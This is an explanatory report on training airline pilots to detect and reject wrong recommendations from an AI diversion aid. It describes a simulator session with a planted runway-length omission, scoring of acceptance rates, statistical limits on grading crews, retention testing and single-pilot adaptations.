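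Michael Varney, who helped to create evidence-based training, argues that many programmes have drifted towards assessing pilots instead of developing them, according to Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026). Varney was about to present a new framework for designing such programmes, so the claim needs independent support. Assessment is still a risk in exercises with wrong advice, because pilots who expect a grade may spend the session looking for the planted error.

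#### What pilots' associations demand

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and IFALPA demand that AI offer pilots options, never a fixed outcome, and indicate how it selected them and how confident it is. They also demand that pilots be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output. They want training to strengthen critical thinking and decision-making under stress, and they reject attempts to promote trust in AI as a branding exercise.

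Some of these demands would protect pilots less than expected. The Hamburg assistant offered up to three airports, but most pilots still chose the one it favoured. A confidence figure doesn't help when the aid is wrong but reports high confidence. The most useful demand for training is that someone can reconstruct what the pilot saw, because a debrief otherwise depends on memory.

The pilot associations ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to use pilots' data only with collective consent, and they oppose using eye tracking for surveillance or punishment. They also insist that only trained pilots assess a pilot's performance, according to African Pilot (2026). Before the first session, an airline should therefore agree with its pilots on who will see the training records and whether the records can affect anyone's licence.

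### A session with an incomplete diversion aid

Nobody has tested the following session as a whole. It takes the most promising measures from the trials and fills the gaps with inference.

The crew's airliner departed with one wheel brake deactivated, which the rules allow. Their diversion aid compares weather, fuel, flying time and runway length, but it calculates landing distance as if all the brakes worked. The defect is recorded in the aircraft's technical log, and the crew can enter it in a separate landing calculator. They can therefore find the evidence against a wrong recommendation, although the aid does not display it.

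In this exercise, the aircraft needs 1,850 m of runway with all its brakes working and 2,100 m with one deactivated. Both figures include a 15% safety margin, which the captain may give up in an emergency. Without that margin, the aircraft needs about 1,830 m with one brake deactivated.

| Case | Time to decide | Aid's recommendation | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination closes an hour before landing | Ample | Wrong: a 2,000 m runway, when a 2,800 m runway is 12 minutes further | Find the missing factor and reject the advice |
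| Destination closes and the headwind is strong | Ample | Right: it avoids the crew's usual alternate, where they would arrive with too little fuel | Give up their own first choice |
| Smoke in the cabin | Very short | Right: the same 2,000 m runway, with the next airport 12 minutes further | Accept quickly |
| Smoke in the cabin | Very short | Wrong: a 1,700 m runway, when a 2,800 m runway is two minutes further | Reject the advice after one prepared check |

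The 2,000 m runway is a poor choice when the destination closes but the right choice when there is smoke on board. To pass, crews therefore have to work out whether an omission matters in the situation at hand, rather than learn that it always makes the advice wrong. Wrong advice appears both with and without time pressure, so crews can't use time pressure to tell whether the advice is wrong. Crews should fly the cases in different orders.

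The strong-headwind case works only if most crews would choose their usual alternate without the aid. The airline should first try every case on some pilots without the aid. If nearly all of them notice the fuel problem, the headwind case does not test whether crews can accept a correction.

#### The steps

When there is time, the crew works through each case as follows.

1. **Briefing.** Before the flight, the instructor explains which data the aid uses, how old they may be and what it does not consider. The list includes aircraft defects, other traffic and repair facilities, so that it doesn't reveal which omission will matter.
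2. **Independent assessment.** With the recommendation hidden, each pilot writes down an airport, the main reason for choosing it and a confidence rating. They do not discuss the choice yet.
3. **Spoken decisions.** The first officer announces a choice and gives the reason, and then the captain does the same.
4. **Recommendation.** The crew reveals the aid's choice and compares it with their own.
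5. **Named check.** The captain asks which missing factor could rule out the recommended airport, and names one pilot to check it while the other looks after the aircraft. The pilot who checks reads out the result: "2,100 metres needed, 2,000 available."
6. **Final decision.** The crew chooses an airport and says what new information would change the choice.
7. **Debriefing.** The instructor asks both pilots what they checked and what they found, and only then shows them the recording.

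The crew has to make the named check even if both pilots and the aid agree. Both pilots may have forgotten the brake and chosen the short runway themselves, in which case the aid's agreement would only reassure them. If there is a disagreement, the crew also has to compare the competing airports against the same criteria.

The check also has to use a source that does not contain the aid's mistake. If the pilot opens the landing calculator but leaves it set for an aircraft with all its brakes working, it will show 1,850 m and appear to confirm the recommendation. An instructor who recorded only that the pilot opened the calculator would count this as a successful check.

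In the debriefing, a pilot who gave up a correct first choice should explain what prompted the change. It is also useful to ask this of a pilot who gave up a wrong choice, because a pilot in the habit of accepting good advice without a particular reason will accept bad advice too. If the instructor shows the recording first, the pilots' answers can no longer reveal what they had taken in at the time.

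#### Which steps have support from trials

| Part of the session | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Experiencing wrong advice | Trials with engineering students found more checking, but only of the function that had failed |
| Assessing the situation before seeing the advice | Trials with laypeople and radiologists, but not with pilots; the radiologists also became less likely to accept right advice |
| Briefing on omissions | Inference; a general statement of limits did not protect many pilots in the Hamburg scenario |
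| First officer speaks first | Inference from how one captain described normal practice |
| Named check | Inference; an extra person without a specific checking task did not reduce students' errors |
| Debriefing from a recording | Inference from pilots' false memories of what they had seen |
| Cases where the aid is right and the crew is wrong | Inference from the risk of teaching general distrust |

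The two parts supported by trials are also the hardest to reproduce on the line. Crews can't assess the situation first if the aid displays its recommendation as soon as the destination closes. Before teaching this step, an airline should ask the manufacturer for a way to hide the recommendation until the crew requests it. Otherwise, pilots will practise a procedure they can't use in the aircraft.

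A successful trial of the whole session would not show which steps had helped. An airline with enough crews could leave out the independent assessment for half of them and keep everything else the same. If both groups did equally well, the simpler procedure would be better to teach.

### When there is no time to decide first

An airliner with a ground speed of 420 knots covers seven nautical miles a minute. If its crew spends three minutes discussing airports while flying directly away from the nearest one, it will land there about six minutes later than if it had turned back immediately, because it also has to cover the extra distance on the way back. That delay could be fatal with smoke in the cabin, but it hardly matters if the destination airport closes while the aircraft is still an hour away.

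In the smoke cases, the crew should therefore immediately turn towards the nearest plausible airport and look at the recommendation. They can do some of the assessment in cruise, before anything goes wrong. For example, they can enter the deactivated brake in the landing calculator and note that they need 1,830 m of runway in an emergency and 2,100 m otherwise. Checking a recommended runway then takes a few seconds.

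In the Hamburg experiment, the plans pilots made in normal flight helped mainly in urgent emergencies, the kind they had expected. A crew should therefore prepare two plans, one for landing as soon as possible and one for a diversion with time to spare.

Regular use in normal flight would also help pilots learn what the aid leaves out. According to DLR, clear information about a system's limits, suitable training and the gradual introduction of new functions are crucial for trust. An airline could begin by letting crews compare the aid's suggestions with their own plans on ordinary flights, before they have to use it in an emergency.

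The instructor should also vary the time available in smaller steps, with ten minutes in one case and four in another. Pilots have to judge how much of the procedure they have time for, and a course with only very relaxed and very urgent cases would make that judgement too easy.

### Scoring both right and wrong advice

The score needs to include both how often a crew accepts wrong advice and how often it accepts right advice, because a crew can avoid every wrong recommendation by ignoring the aid. The following example assumes that the aid is right 90% of the time and that crews make a poor choice whenever they reject right advice or accept wrong advice.

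| Type of crew | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Difference in percentage points | Poor choices per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Fairly trusting | 30% | 95% | 65 | 75 |
| Suspicious | 10% | 70% | 60 | 280 |
| Checks well | 10% | 95% | 85 | 55 |

A course that turned fairly trusting crews into suspicious ones would nearly quadruple the number of poor choices, and the crews would do worse than if they had accepted all the advice. The course would still look like a great success if the airline measured only how crews responded to wrong advice. The difference between the two rates is a useful summary of how well crews tell good advice from bad, but it can't replace the rates themselves, because it hardly changes between the fairly trusting and the suspicious crews.

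Real diversions complicate the count because several airports may be acceptable. A crew that rejects a sound recommendation and lands safely at another good airport has done no harm. Before the session, experienced pilots who have not seen the aid's advice should rate every airport in each case as good, acceptable or poor. The airline can then score how good the crew's final choice was separately from whether they accepted the advice.

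The instructor can use the pilots' written first choices to decide what to teach. If both pilots chose well at first and then switched to the aid's poor choice, the crew needs practice in questioning the aid. If the crew chose the poor airport from the start, it also needs practice in choosing diversions.

In every case, including those where the aid is right, the instructor can score whether somebody named a relevant omission, used an independent source and correctly reported what it showed. The spacecraft life-support trials suggest that these scores may identify crews at risk before they make a mistake.

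### Why one session cannot grade a crew

Suppose an airline passed only crews that rejected three wrong recommendations in a row. A crew that accepts half of all wrong advice would still pass one time in eight (0.5³), and a much better crew, which accepts only 10%, would fail 27% of the time. The session described here has just two wrong recommendations, and the weaker crew would reject both one time in four.

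Even a long record of rejecting wrong advice leaves considerable doubt about how often a crew would accept it. A crew that accepts wrong advice 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of accepting none in 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an acceptance therefore only make rates above about 10% unlikely. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 such trials, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

With two sessions a year and two wrong recommendations in each, 30 trials would take seven and a half years, and the software would have changed many times by then. Airline pilots also usually fly with different colleagues on each trip, so there would be no fixed crew to grade. And trials in one session are not independent, because a crew that has just caught one wrong recommendation will look harder for the next.

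In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks designers to ensure that an AI system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", which no practical test could demonstrate. A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptance rate for wrong advice and a minimum for right advice in specified situations, and say how many crews the manufacturer must test.

Pooled results are much more informative. If 100 crews each face one wrong recommendation and 30 accept it, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 22% to 40%. That is precise enough for an airline to know it has a problem. To compare two courses, the airline would need more crews, about 150 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 40% to 25%.

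The result would still apply mainly to the cases in the test. Testing a hundred crews on the deactivated brake would tell the airline little about how crews handle other omissions. Pilots also talk to each other, and by the second week many will have heard about the brake. The airline needs several equivalent cases with different omissions, and should assign them to crews at random.

For an individual pilot, a session's results are best used as feedback. An instructor can tell the pilot that they accepted a runway without entering the defect, and have them practise entering it. This feedback is useful even though the session does not establish how often the pilot makes that mistake.

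### Suspicion that fades and how to test retention

Half the recommendations in this session are wrong, while an aid that an airline would use might be wrong in one case in 100. Pilots will soon notice that the simulator advice is unreliable and start checking everything. Their behaviour in the session may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour on the line, where they will see long runs of correct recommendations. The life-support trials also did not establish that such caution prevents errors for long.

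Too many planted errors could also undermine pilots' confidence in their own judgement. Halldale reported that a session at a 2026 training conference would cover how simulator scenarios and instructor feedback can strengthen or weaken that confidence. Less confident pathologists relied slightly more on their AI, so pilots who repeatedly fall for planted errors might come to depend more on the aid. This is speculative, but an airline could test it by comparing pilots' confidence ratings before and after the course.

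The solution is to separate teaching from testing. In the teaching session, the instructor can tell crews that some of the advice will be wrong and give them as many examples as they need. The test should come later, during ordinary simulator training. If a crew receives ten recommendations on each of two visits a year, the airline might make one of the 20 wrong. The pilots should know that this can happen, but not when. One trial a year is too few to grade a crew, but the results provide good data when combined across a large fleet.

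A test of retention should then work as follows:

1. The airline randomly assigns crews to the course or to the same amount of simulator time on diversions with only correct advice. This separates the effect of wrong advice from that of extra practice.
2. It tests some crews from each group the next day, others after six months and others after a year. Each crew takes only one test, because the test itself is a reminder.
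3. Half the tests use the omission from the course, and half use a new one, such as an airport that cannot repair the aircraft.
4. Every test also includes right advice that contradicts the crew's likely first choice.

Suppose untrained crews accept 40% of wrong advice, while trained crews accept 15% the day after training and 30% at their next simulator visit six months later. The benefit of training would fall from 25 percentage points to 10, so a next-day test alone would overstate the lasting benefit. Confirming a 10-point benefit would take about 360 crews in each group, which is more than many airlines have, but several airlines could use the same cases and combine their results.

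If crews still catch the omission taught in the course but miss the new one, they have remembered a fact about the aid but have not learned to ask what is missing. That fact is useful but may go out of date. EASA told Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that under the current proposal certified systems would not be allowed to learn while in operation, and updates would have to go through a controlled and documented process. An airline can therefore list the omissions in each software version and decide with each update whether pilots need a notice or another session.

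Recordings from ordinary flights could show whether crews still open an independent source before accepting a recommendation, which simulator tests can't establish. The airline could then compare trained and untrained pilots without waiting for the aid to fail. It would need the pilots' consent, and should publish only group totals internally so that nobody opens a weather report just to have it recorded. Once a year, crews should also choose a diversion without the aid, to reveal any loss of skill.

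### A pilot flying alone

A single pilot can't hear a colleague's choice before giving an opinion, or hand over the flying while checking a runway, so the worked session has to change. The pilot says the choice aloud or enters it in the aid before revealing the recommendation, which also creates a record for the debriefing. The named check becomes a single item that the pilot prepares in cruise and completes with the autopilot on. When the pilot has to fly by hand close to the ground, there may be no safe moment to consult an adviser.

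A second opinion from someone on the ground is useful only if it is independent. A dispatcher who uses the same planning software may see the same recommendation and agree with it for the same reason. The pilot should ask for a particular fact, such as whether the airport can take the aircraft, before mentioning the aid's choice. Asking "Do you agree with this airport?" invites the dispatcher to defer as well.

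A second AI system has the same weakness if it uses the same data. Even with separate data, two language models can make the same mistake, as several did about the cowl flap in an engine fire. An airline or manufacturer that relies on one AI to check another would have to measure how often both are wrong in the same case.

The Hamburg results apply more directly to single pilots than to airline crews, because everyone in that experiment decided alone. Many single pilots fly privately or in business aviation, where some rarely train in a simulator. In October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini told a business aviation safety meeting that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026). A pilot could practise at least part of that skill at home with diversion cases on a tablet. This would be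 cheap and allow many more trials, although it would not reproduce the workload of flying.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA says that where an AI system replaces one of two people, the operator must review its procedures so that they work at least as well as they did with both. Applying this standard to wrong advice requires comparing pairs with single pilots, which the experiments with professional crews didn't do. A trial could randomly assign pilots to fly the same diversion cases alone, in pairs, or alone with a dispatcher on the radio. If pairs accepted wrong advice as often as single pilots, single pilots would meet the standard for wrong advice, but that would not make single-pilot flying safe.
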